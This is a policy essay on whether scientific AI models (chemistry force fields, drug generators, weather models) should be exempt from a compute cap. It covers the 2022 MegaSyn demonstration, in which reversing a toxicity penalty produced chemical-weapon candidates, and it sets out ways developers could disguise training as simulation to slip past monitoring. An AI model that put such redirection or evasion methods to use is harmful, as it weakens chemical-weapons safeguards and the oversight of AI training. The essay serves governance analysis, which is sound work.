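A force field takes the position and element of every atom in a structure and predicts the structure's energy and the force on each atom. A simulation program uses those forces to move the atoms slightly, recalculates the forces, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Density functional theory (DFT) can also supply the forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, while a learned force field's grows in proportion to that number. A learned force field can therefore take less than a second where DFT takes hours.

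Meta's Universal Models for Atoms (UMA) are among the broadest force fields. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (*UMA*, 2025) trained them on 459 million structures, including molecules, metals, catalysts and porous materials. Without further training, a single model often matched or beat models built for one of these areas. The largest version raised the success rate in a test on catalysts by about a quarter. The medium version was nearly as accurate as DFT at estimating the energy needed to bend a drug molecule into the shape in which it binds to a protein.

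Most of those tests compare UMA with DFT, which is itself an approximation. *UniFFBench* (2025) instead compares force fields with experimental measurements. The models it tested differed in speed by a factor of four, but by a factor of more than 53 once the researchers accounted for how often each completed a simulation. One of UMA's known limitations is that its small and medium versions treat two molecules more than 6 ångströms (less than a billionth of a metre) apart as if they had no effect on each other.

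Wood and colleagues describe their aim as "general-purpose models", but they mean general within chemistry. UMA outputs energies, forces and stresses, so it would not meet the European Commission's criterion however much compute was used to train it. The model does not propose molecules, and it contains no measurements of how substances affect a living body.

### The 2022 toxicity demonstration

Drug-discovery models often do learn from such measurements. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, published a test of how someone might misuse one. They had prepared it for Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* describes how the series monitors the effects of advances in chemistry and biology on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

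The company's generator, MegaSyn, proposes possible drugs and normally penalises those likely to be toxic. Urbina and colleagues reversed the penalty so that it favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours, MegaSyn listed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and many new structures. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team needed only a little programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac.

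Nobody made any of the molecules, so no experiment tested the software's prediction that some would be more toxic than existing weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design, concludes that the demonstration showed how easily a drug generator can be redirected and how many candidates the search then produces. It did not show that the particular molecules were toxic. The known weapons on the list are the best evidence that the search was moving toward dangerous molecules, but an attacker would not have needed AI to find those.

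### Why scientific purpose does not imply safety

The demonstration supports a general argument against a scientific exemption. A good drug has to act on the body without poisoning it, so drug developers need a model that can distinguish harmful molecules from harmless ones. Such a model can rank molecules by toxicity, and a user can select the most toxic ones instead of the least toxic.

The model's weights do not record which purpose the developer intended. An inspector could establish that a network predicts toxicity, but not whether its next user wants to avoid toxic molecules or find them. MegaSyn itself has an ordinary medical use. *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2* describes how researchers used it to produce 200 designs for an antiviral drug and selected two for synthesis. An exemption for models with a scientific or medical purpose would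 cover MegaSyn. Its developer could honestly state such a purpose, but the statement would not show what other people could do with the software.

Choosing training data with good intentions does not solve the problem either. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse UMA and say they reduce the risk by training on datasets designed for beneficial applications, but MegaSyn's data also served a beneficial purpose. A better reason for confidence in UMA is that its training data consists of physical quantities, with no information about toxicity.

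The argument therefore applies only to models that have learned what chemicals do to living things. It gives no reason to fear a model that has learned only which crystals are stable. A materials model may still have military uses, such as finding harder armour or better magnets, but these fall far short of the mass harm that a misuse rule is meant to prevent.

### Synthesis as the main barrier

One reply is that a list of molecules is not a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) accepts that drug design tools can be misused and thinks almost anyone in the field could have reversed the penalty, but considers a real threat very unlikely. The post argues that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical and affordable to make, and that a weapon needs physical properties that a toxicity model ignores. It adds that attackers don't need new chemical weapons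 because existing ones are deadly enough.

The laboratory results for crystals support the point about synthesis. Experts chose the four most promising of MatterGen's tens of thousands of candidates, and three still failed. The comparison is loose, because making a new crystal and making a drug-like molecule are different problems.

Automation may make the laboratory work easier. A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day without human operators. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) describes a laboratory that searches through hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. But such laboratories are few and easy to spot, so a government could require their operators to check what customers ask them to make. It could require the same of companies that make molecules to order. Neither check requires knowing which model proposed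 the molecule.

If synthesis is the real barrier, most of the regulation should target synthesis. But the model could still contribute to harm, even if it is not enough to cause it by itself.

### Existing chemical controls

Another reply is that the law already covers the danger. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and defines a weapon by its intended purpose, so it bans a newly designed poison as well as a familiar one. Governments also control the sale of many ingredients.

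These rules apply to substances and the people who handle them, and do not require developers to secure their models. Controls on ingredients also depend on lists of known chemicals. Von Csefalvay concedes that attackers would be interested in a weapon that fell outside those lists, but argues that the models of 2022 did not help anyone find one. That judgement is four years old and needs checking against newer models. If it no longer holds, the best remedy is probably to update the lists and require suppliers to assess unfamiliar molecules, because a compute rule would still not cover the design software.

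### Whether a cap would reach these models

The most powerful reply is that the dangerous models are too small for any compute cap to matter. Suppose the 2015 Mac ran at 10^12 FLOP/s, a generous figure for such a machine. In six hours it could perform

10^12 × 6 × 3,600 ≈ 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP

which is less than a four-hundred-thousandth of the 10^22 at which the MIRI draft starts to require approval. This leaves out the generator's earlier training. If that took a thousand times as much compute, the total would still be only a tenth of what it took to train RFdiffusion, the protein design program.

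UMA is much larger. Wood and colleagues estimate training compute as C ≈ κ × N × D, where N is the number of parameters that take part in each calculation, D the number of atoms processed and κ the number of operations per parameter and atom. For a language model κ is 6, but for UMA's medium version it is about 270, because the network reuses its parameters for every pair of neighbouring atoms. If the same value holds for the largest version, which has 700 million parameters and processed about 1.1 × 10^11 atoms in its main training stage, that stage took

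270 × (7 × 10^8) × (1.1 × 10^11) ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This fits the team's estimate of a budget on the order of 10^22 FLOP. The language-model formula would give a figure 45 times too low. An estimate from chip time would be too high, as it was for GraphCast. The main stage ran for 25 days on 128 H100s, which would come to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 50 percent utilisation, but the operation count implies that the chips reached only about 8 percent of their peak speed.

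The estimates for MatterGen and GNoME are rougher. MatterGen's training structures contain at most 12 million atoms. If each atom took as much compute as in the medium UMA, a thousand passes through the data would take about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP. GNoME's networks for predicting energy are small. If each of their three calculation steps used 300,000 parameters for every pair of neighbouring atoms, and a crystal had 500 such pairs, training ten networks on the initial 69,000 materials for 1,000 passes would take about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Later training rounds used more data, but even a hundred times as much would bring the total to only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

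| Model or run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| UMA, largest version, main stage | 2.1 × 10^22 | Approval needed |
| UMA, medium version, main stage | 1.2 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| MatterGen | about 10^20 | No approval needed |
| GNoME's energy networks, initial data | about 10^18 | No approval needed |
| 2022 toxicity run | about 10^16 | No approval needed |

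None of these comes near a cap of 10^24, but larger force fields could reach it. A model seven times as large as the largest UMA, trained on seven times as much data, would do so, because training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data. Unlike weather researchers, chemists can produce new training data by running more DFT calculations. Merchant and colleagues describe this as an advantage over language and vision, and found that their models kept improving as the data grew.

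It is less clear that chemists need models that large. Wood and colleagues found that all sizes of UMA did well on a leading test of crystal stability, and concluded that larger models were unlikely to improve the scores. In March 2026 they added results for a new small version that uses about an eighth as many parameters per calculation as the medium version. It was more accurate on several tests of materials because of changes in its design, training and data, but the medium version was still better on catalysts.

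### Separate treatment for materials and drug models

The argument from toxicity is therefore a poor reason to keep chemistry models under a compute cap. Granting or refusing an exemption would have made no difference to the 2022 demonstration. The argument does show that a model should not qualify for an exemption just because it carries a label such as "scientific", "medical" or "drug discovery", and that exempt models should stay subject to every other rule on dangerous chemicals and misuse.

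A workable dividing line is whether a model has learned from data about how chemicals affect living things. Models trained only on structures, energies, forces and other physical properties, such as MatterGen, GNoME and UMA, are on the safer side. These models don't yet need an exemption from a cap of 10^24, but the law could let the regulator grant one if developers show that larger models bring real gains. In the MIRI draft's approval tier, they should have the same presumption of approval as weather models. The largest UMA model would already benefit from this presumption.

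Drug generators and toxicity predictors should remain under the common cap, which places no burden on their developers at today's sizes. If someone proposes a drug model large enough to need approval, inspectors should examine what it will learn about toxicity before training begins. A language model trained on chemistry papers should also stay under the common cap because it is a general-purpose model.

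The dividing line cannot stop someone from adding toxicity data to a model later. MatterGen learned to aim for stiffness from 5,000 examples, and a user can attach a small toxicity predictor to a published molecule generator with very little compute. Wood and colleagues attach acceptable-use terms to UMA's weights, but such terms do not physically prevent misuse. The line is still useful for deciding who may train a large model, because it spares materials researchers a review designed for drug models.

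Small toxicity models need a different kind of rule. A lower compute threshold, like the one for biological models, would have to cover ordinary laptops. A duty to report every model that predicts toxicity would burden the companies that use such models to keep medicines and household products safe. Von Csefalvay fears that such regulation would obstruct research without stopping a determined state, which seems right for a broad reporting duty. It would be more practical to prohibit the deliberate search for chemical weapons, whatever software is used, and to have developers restrict access to tools unusually good at finding them. Urbina and colleagues proposed that developers restrict access voluntarily, by offering models through an online service they control.

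## Telling AI training apart from scientific simulation

Chemists, physicists and weather scientists run simulations on many of the same supercomputers that train scientific AI models. A simulation solves known equations and involves no learning, but it uses the same kind of arithmetic as training. A limit that counted every operation would therefore restrict a lot of science that doesn't involve AI.

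### How quickly a supercomputer reaches the limits

The TOP500 list ranks publicly reported supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations in a test called High Performance Linpack. Five are exascale machines, which perform at least 10^18 operations per second. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that China's LineShine kept first place in November 2026. The measured speeds below come from TOP500 (2026).

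| Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2.198 × 10^18 | 13 hours | 5.3 days |
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 × 10^18 | 15 hours | 6.4 days |
| Frontier, United States | 1.353 × 10^18 | 21 hours | 8.6 days |
| Aurora, United States | 1.012 × 10^18 | 27 hours | 11.4 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | 1.000 × 10^18 | 28 hours | 11.6 days |

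In one day at its measured speed, Frontier performs

(1.353 × 10^18) × 86,400 ≈ 1.17 × 10^23 FLOP

which is more than the 2023 US order's threshold for biological models. In nine days it passes 10^24, the cap in the MIRI draft. Nine days is about 2.5 percent of the machine's year, a share that a large research project could plausibly receive.

Linpack suits these machines unusually well. Many simulations run far more slowly because they spend most of their time fetching data from memory. On a second benchmark that more closely resembles such work, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of its Linpack speed. At that rate it would need 53 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, but only about five to reach 10^22, where the MIRI draft starts to require approval. A limit of 10^26 raw operations would be much less of a problem, since Frontier would need more than two years at its Linpack speed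 to reach it.

The US order and the EU's AI Act avoid the problem by applying their thresholds to the training of a model. The Federal Register text of the order defines an AI model as any AI-based part of an information system that turns inputs into outputs by "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques". It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, among other things. A conventional weather simulation arguably fits both definitions, and the threshold doesn't apply to it only because nobody trained it.

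### Defining training by what it changes

Training changes a model's stored parameters, which the model then applies to new inputs, whereas a simulation leaves its equations unchanged. The European Commission uses this distinction for models without systemic risk, defining their training compute as all compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

Some conventional scientific methods resemble AI training. Before each forecast, a weather centre adjusts its estimate of the current atmosphere until the simulation fits recent observations. Some centres do this by working backwards through the simulation, much as training works backwards through a network. But the adjusted numbers describe the weather at one time, and the centre replaces them for the next forecast. Climate scientists also tune coefficients in their equations and keep them, but there are far fewer of these than the millions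 of parameters in a typical neural network. A definition could exclude both activities by covering only models with at least, say, 100,000 parameters that the developer keeps for use on new inputs.

The same definition can be too narrow for AI. In reinforcement learning, the model's practice attempts can take more computation than the updates based on them, and a developer might argue that the attempts contribute only indirectly. The Commission's definition for the 10^25 threshold is broader and generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A cap needs a similarly broad definition, or developers could leave out much of the computation used to develop their strongest models.

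### Number precision and chip type

An inspector who cannot read the code could check how many bits a machine uses for each number. Much simulation uses 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Training usually works with 16-bit or shorter numbers, and chip makers build special circuits for them. According to NERSC, a US government supercomputing centre, Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 311.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations.

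Numerical precision is useful for telling AI training apart from simulation, but it makes a poor legal boundary because there are exceptions on both sides. Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*, trained their small chemistry models at full precision, but started the medium and large ones at lower precision and finished them in 32-bit arithmetic. Simulations increasingly mix high- and low-precision arithmetic. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) describes mixed-precision calculation as crucial for both AI and scientific simulation.

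A developer could also train in 64-bit arithmetic to make the work look like a simulation. Training would take at least 16 times as long on an A100. The slowdown would be smaller on LineShine, which is only 3.6 times as fast on the mixed-precision benchmark as on the 64-bit one.

Precision may work better as a restriction on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on speed and precision among the controls in the MIRI draft. A government could, for example, license a machine for simulation on condition that its owner disables the 16-bit circuits. Training would then be slow whatever the users said they were doing. But scientists could no longer use the machine efficiently for AI or for mixed-precision simulation.

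Chip type is an even weaker guide to whether a machine is training AI or running simulations. Four of the five exascale machines rely on GPUs or similar accelerators. JUPITER uses accelerators from Nvidia, whose chips are also widely used in commercial AI data centres. A rule that treated any cluster of accelerators as an AI cluster would include all four machines, whatever they were running.

It would also miss LineShine, which uses only central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips found in every computer. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, attributes this design to US export controls, which prevented the Shenzhen centre from using American GPUs. Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, reports that each processor can perform 60.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, three times the A100's maximum, and supports instructions for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work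 in training. Koopmanschap and Barten leave CPUs out of their analysis of treaty enforcement and call for further research on whether such chips could be used for violations, and LineShine makes that research more urgent.

### Power and communication patterns

Training also leaves traces in how a cluster uses power, memory and its internal network. Each chip usually works on different examples and repeatedly exchanges updates with all the others. A simulation of the atmosphere or of a metal typically divides space into blocks, and each chip mainly exchanges data with the chips handling neighbouring blocks. But some simulations also need every chip to communicate with every other, so this pattern is not conclusive evidence of training.

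Software can combine several such signals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers trained on data such as records from an MIT cluster identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used the whole cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and the processor and memory activity of individual machines. Another promising signal is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, the basic step of a neural network.

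That accuracy is good enough for a first check but not for accusing anyone. Suppose a classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, and 10 of every 1,000 jobs on a supercomputer are AI training while the rest are simulations. It would catch nine or ten of the training jobs and wrongly flag about 50 simulations, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who disguise training as other work, and that accuracy falls when developers spread a run across several providers.

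Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished AI training from simulation could not be used to determine whether an exemption applied. A lawful weather model and a prohibited language model can use nearly the same network design, and the classifier would correctly label both as training. An inspector has to look at the data or the code to tell them apart.

AI training is harder to identify from power use alone. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a large language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The Frontier supercomputer draws 24,607 kilowatts during the Linpack test, so a run like BLOOM's would add 0.6 percent to its electricity use and could easily go unnoticed. A run that filled the whole machine would be obvious, but its power use could look much like that of a climate or molecular simulation. Ansari found no published study of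 how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as training.

### Declared work and inspection

The remaining approach is to ask operators what their machines are doing and check the answers. Public supercomputing centres already have much of the information needed, because scientists apply for computing time and the centres record how much each project uses. A regulator could require every project above a certain size to declare whether it trains a model, and examine only the large ones. The biggest scientific machines are few and mostly well known, although the public lists are incomplete. Cozma, for example, describes LineShine as the first Chinese submission to the TOP500 in nine years.

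An inspector could check a declaration by having the centre save the state of a simulation at intervals, then rerunning a short stretch with the declared code. The results may not match exactly, because a parallel machine can add numbers in a different order each time. This causes tiny rounding differences, which soon grow in a chaotic system such as the weather. Keeping the rerun short and allowing a stated tolerance avoids most of this difficulty. The inspector also has to confirm that the declared work accounts for all the machine's time, since an undeclared training job could run alongside a real simulation.

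Koopmanschap and Barten would combine reruns with cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and on-chip monitoring. They consider this technically sufficient for declared facilities, mainly because inspectors could switch the hardware off as a fallback. Doing so at a scientific centre would enforce the treaty but also stop the centre's research.

On-chip monitoring would be the least intrusive option, but it is not ready. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and are weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant versions might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. A counter that records only the number of operations would still not distinguish training from simulation. It would also need to record the type of operation, or the inspector would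 have to compare the total with the declared jobs.

Secrecy is a harder problem for some centres. El Capitan belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses it to simulate nuclear weapons. The US government seems very unlikely to show weapons code to the MIRI draft's Chinese inspectors to prove that it was not training a model. For such machines, a treaty would have to either rely on evidence that does not reveal the calculation, such as network measurements or disabled 16-bit circuits, or accept a gap in verification.

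### Simulations that contain or feed AI models

Scientists often replace a slow part of a simulation with a neural network. A climate model, for example, might use one to estimate the effect of clouds too small for its grid. If the network is already trained, the simulation only runs it, which isn't training no matter how many operations it takes. The compute originally used to train the network counts once.

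The position changes if the network keeps learning during the simulation. Some developers train a network by comparing the whole simulation's output with observations and working backwards through both the equations and the network. The equations then contribute directly to parameter updates, even though nothing in them is learned. Counting the compute for the entire loop is simplest, because separating the equations from the network would encourage developers to label parts of the network as physics.

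In other cases, the simulation runs first and produces the training data. The archive used to train AI weather models is one example, but chemistry has a clearer one because the amount of computation is known.

### The Open Molecules 2025 dataset

Open Molecules 2025, or OMol25, contains the results of more than 100 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations. Levine and colleagues produced it at Meta with academic and government partners so that others could train learned force fields. It covers 83 elements and structures of up to 350 atoms.

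Levine and colleagues report that the released dataset took 6 billion CPU core-hours. Berkeley Lab, which co-led the project, quotes its researcher Samuel Blau giving the figure as "six billion CPU hours". His comparison with laptops shows that this also means core-hours, not hours on whole processors, which often have dozens of cores. He says the calculations would take 1,000 typical laptops more than 50 years, and 6 billion hours spread over that much laptop time is about 14 cores per laptop.

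Most of the work ran on Meta servers that would otherwise have been idle, and these were of several types, so any conversion to operations is approximate. NERSC lists a peak of 39.2 billion FLOP/s for each core of the AMD processors in its Perlmutter supercomputer. If Meta's cores were similar and ran at peak speed throughout, the total would be

(6 × 10^9) × 3,600 × (3.92 × 10^10) ≈ 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP

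Chemistry software rarely comes near peak speed. At 10 percent of peak, the total would be 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The main training stage of the largest version of UMA, Meta's force field, took about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Producing this one part of its training data therefore took between 4 and 40 times as much computation as training the model. Whether to count simulation matters far more here than any error in estimating the training run.

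### What the EU accounting rule would count

UMA is outside the EU rules for general-purpose models, but the drafters of a cap may well copy the Commission's guidelines, which are the most detailed account of how to treat generated data. The guidelines count the compute used to generate data towards the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but not towards the 10^23 threshold.

A developer has to count the "forward passes" used to generate private synthetic data, meaning the operations a neural network performs as it turns inputs into outputs. This includes operations for discarded results, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the operations for all 100 go into the total. The computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

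OMol25 is public under a licence that permits almost any use, so the simulations behind it add nothing to the total. If Meta had kept the data private, it would be unclear whether the simulations counted. A DFT calculation solves equations and has no forward pass, so on a literal reading they still would not count. Only a small part of the work would count, because Levine and colleagues generated some of the structures with learned models, which made forward passes. But the Commission also says that developers should generally include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the simulations contributed to UMA's.

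| Accounting rule | Counted from OMol25 (FLOP) | UMA's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 0 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| EU cumulative rule, with the data public | 0 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| EU cumulative rule, if the data were private, read literally | Forward passes of the learned models only | Probably little more than 2.1 × 10^22 |
| All compute that contributed | 8.5 × 10^22 to 8.5 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 to 8.7 × 10^23 |

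The last row leaves out the simulations behind UMA's other training data, which could raise the total. It also leaves out calculations that failed Levine and colleagues' quality checks and any that were cut off when Meta reclaimed a server. The 6 billion core-hours are for the released dataset, so the work done may have been greater. That extra work would count under the Commission's rule on discarded data if the rule applied to physics simulations.

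The guidelines also do not specify when data must become public. A laboratory might train on a private dataset and publish the data a year later, as scientists often do after their paper appears. Under a reporting threshold, the developer could correct its reported figure afterwards, but under a cap, the training run might be illegal at first and become lawful once the data is published. The law should therefore classify the data by its status on the day the run begins.

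Physical simulation is better left out of the total counted toward a compute cap, whether or not the results are public. The cap uses computation as a rough measure of how capable a model may become, and training on the results of even a billion hours of density functional theory (DFT) calculations only improves a model's knowledge of molecules. Counting simulations would also penalise laboratories for making their data more accurate. Developers should still declare them, because inspectors need to account for how the machine's time was used.

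Data written by another AI model is different, and here the exclusion for public data is too generous for a cap. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A language model with 100 billion parameters that wrote 10 trillion tokens of training text would perform

2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

or twice the MIRI draft's cap. Under the EU rule, the company could remove all of it from the count by publishing the text. Someone else who downloads a public dataset often cannot find out how much computation produced it, which is a good reason not to count it for them. The company that generated it does know, and should have to include it.

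A similar distinction works when developers train robots or game-playing agents in simulated worlds. The operations the agent uses to act and learn count, but the arithmetic that moves the simulated objects around it does not, unless a neural network generates the world.

### Limits on computing clusters

Some rules apply to a machine's speed instead of the total number of operations in a run, which makes it harder to exempt simulation. The 2023 US executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI".

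In Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold for computing clusters, the phrase "for training AI" could describe the cluster's purpose or the kind of speed being measured. The second reading seems more natural, because the order refers to theoretical capacity and to "potential" large clusters. Under that reading, the owner of a supercomputer used only for physics would have to report it if it could train AI at the threshold speed.

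TOP500 speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic, so they cannot be compared directly with the limit of 10^20 operations per second. El Capitan's theoretical 64-bit peak is 2.8 × 10^18. If its chips are 16 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, as the A100's fastest circuits are, its training speed would be about 4.5 × 10^19, just under half the limit. The other exascale machines have lower 64-bit peaks, and they would still be below the limit even if this method underestimated their 16-bit speed by a factor of two. With 8-bit numbers, though, El Capitan might reach 9 × 10^19, and chip makers often quote higher speeds that rely on skipping zeros. The order did not specify a number format, so a successor should specify one.

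The MIRI draft sets its limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Larger clusters must be in facilities that inspectors monitor, regardless of what the clusters are used for. At the H100 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s that the Commission uses, 16 chips come to 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 51 A100s. Many university departments own more than that. The slowest machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list reached 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, according to 翁. If its GPUs are 16 times faster at the lower precision used for AI training, it is equivalent to about 46 H100s.

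The machines planned for the US Genesis Mission go much further. The Trump administration launched the mission in November 2025 to speed up research with AI, using supercomputers at the national laboratories and in private companies. The mission aims to train scientific models on government machines that also run simulations. A month earlier, the US Department of Energy had announced two such machines for Argonne National Laboratory: Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. The estimates below assume that each Blackwell chip performs 2 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second.

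| Machine | Speed for training (FLOP/s) | Above the US order's 10^20? | Above the equivalent of 16 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | about 2 × 10^20 | Yes | Yes |
| El Capitan | about 4.5 × 10^19 | No | Yes |
| Equinox | about 2 × 10^19 | No | Yes |
| LineShine | 7.9 × 10^18 (mixed-precision test) | No | Only if its CPUs count as AI chips |
| Slowest machine on the TOP500 list, if it uses GPUs | about 4.6 × 10^16 | No | Yes |

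At half its peak speed, Solstice could perform 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in less than 12 days. Although its purpose is scientific, the case for monitoring it is stronger than for any other machine in the table. The Genesis Mission also plans AI agents that automate research, and these are likely to depend on general-purpose language models. Exempting everything that runs on the mission's computers would therefore exempt the kind of model that a cap is meant to restrict.

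Banning fast clusters would harm science more than requiring their owners to report them. Judging by the speed the AERIS weather team reached on Aurora, the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s from Miotti and colleagues would make that machine illegal even if it ran only simulations. A cluster limit is better used to decide which owners must declare their work and admit inspectors, with the cap itself applied to training runs. Under the MIRI draft's limit, that would still mean monitoring hundreds of ordinary research clusters. A higher limit for machines that only run simulations would reduce the number, but it would be safe only if their owners disabled the low-precision circuits or accepted occasional unannounced checks.

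## Borrowing from research and end-use exemptions in arms and export control

Governments often let scientists use technology that they otherwise restrict. In the late 1980s, the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for forecasting the monsoon. It refused to sell the more powerful model India had asked for, and India accepted conditions meant to keep weapons researchers away from the machine. Export controls and arms treaties contain many exemptions of this kind. Some depend on an intention to publish, others on the purpose, the user, the quantity or the lack of a substitute. Most have led to disputes that anyone drafting an exemption from a compute limit can learn from.

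### Fundamental research and published information in US law

The Export Administration Regulations control US exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, where "technology" means the information needed to develop, make or use something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which proposed the 10^26 reporting rule in 2024, administers the regulations. They do not apply to technology or software that arises from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly" and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

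Researchers and their institutions decide for themselves whether they qualify for this exclusion, and don't have to apply for it. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the intention to publish is enough, even if no journal accepts the work. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) warns its staff that they lose the exclusion if they let a sponsor approve their publications or accept limits on the citizenship of team members. Working at a university does not protect researchers from prosecution. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under the stricter rules for arms exports, because he had given Chinese and Iranian students access to restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

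The exclusion favours careless AI laboratories over careful ones. A laboratory that trains a protein model and plans to release the weights can treat them as unregulated. If tests reveal a hazard and the laboratory decides to keep the weights private, they become subject to the regulations from that moment. An export won't always need a licence, but the laboratory takes on a legal burden it would have avoided by releasing the weights. Researchers may delay publication to protect a patent, or submit voluntarily to a US government review, without losing the exclusion. The regulation doesn't mention private safety reviews that can block a release, so a drafter who wants such reviews for biological models should add them.

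A separate exclusion covers information that is already public, whatever its origin. Its limits became clear in 2013, when the company Defense Distributed posted files for printing a plastic pistol. The State Department ordered the company to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. After years of litigation, the government added an exception in 2020 for firearm files that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), these files stay controlled even after someone posts them online. The code's 2018 edition also controlled published encryption software unless it met certain conditions.

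The firearms exception is the most useful part of the US system for AI because it distinguishes an explanation from a file that a machine can execute. Model weights resemble the printer file, so a law could leave scientists free to publish papers about a hazardous biological model while still controlling its weights. In the United States, such a rule would probably face a constitutional challenge, since courts have sometimes treated code as protected speech. It also couldn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

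### Basic research under Wassenaar and EU law

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of arms and dual-use items to control, exempts "basic scientific research" from its controls on technology. It defines this as experimental or theoretical work that scientists do mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and that is not primarily directed at a specific practical aim. The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, uses the same definition. The exemption depends on the aim of the work, whether or not anyone intends to publish it. Researchers first judge whether their work qualifies, but the national licensing authority may disagree.

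The best-known disagreement was over the H5N1 bird flu virus, which Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper to the American journal *Science*. He obtained one under protest, and the medical centre went to court. In 2013 a district court sided with the government, partly because it thought the work had a practical aim. An appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because the licence had already been granted, and did not decide whether the research was basic.

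A compute law that copied this definition would exempt the wrong models. A weather model would fail the test because it has an obvious practical aim, but a company that trained a very large language model to study how ability grows with compute could argue that it was investigating a fundamental principle. The definition also exempts only technology, and the lists' separate note on software has no research exemption. Whether a model is exempt could therefore depend on whether its weights count as technology or software. The United States classed weights as technology when it introduced a control on them in 2025.

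For biological models, these questions are still hypothetical in Europe. Qureshi and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the EU's dual-use regime covered some biotechnology items but did not list biological model weights or software. The 2025 update of the list added machines that make peptides (short chains of amino acids), but not the models that design proteins. The Commission normally updates the list once a year, so a drafter should check the latest version. Article 4 of the regulation still requires a licence for unlisted items if the exporter knows that they are intended for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

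### End-use and end-user controls on computers and chips

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with an item, and an end-user control depends on who the buyer is. Both require the seller to find this out. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling computers to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, without the required licence, and paid an $8.5 million fine.

US controls on supercomputers have not always made room for civilian science. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to supply many items for any Chinese supercomputer that fits within a set volume and has a theoretical speed of at least 10^17 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. The rule covers weather centres as well as weapons laboratories. China still built LineShine, which is about 22 times as fast as the threshold and uses no American GPUs.

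The main gap in export controls on advanced chips was remote access. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is suspected of selling such access to Chinese companies.

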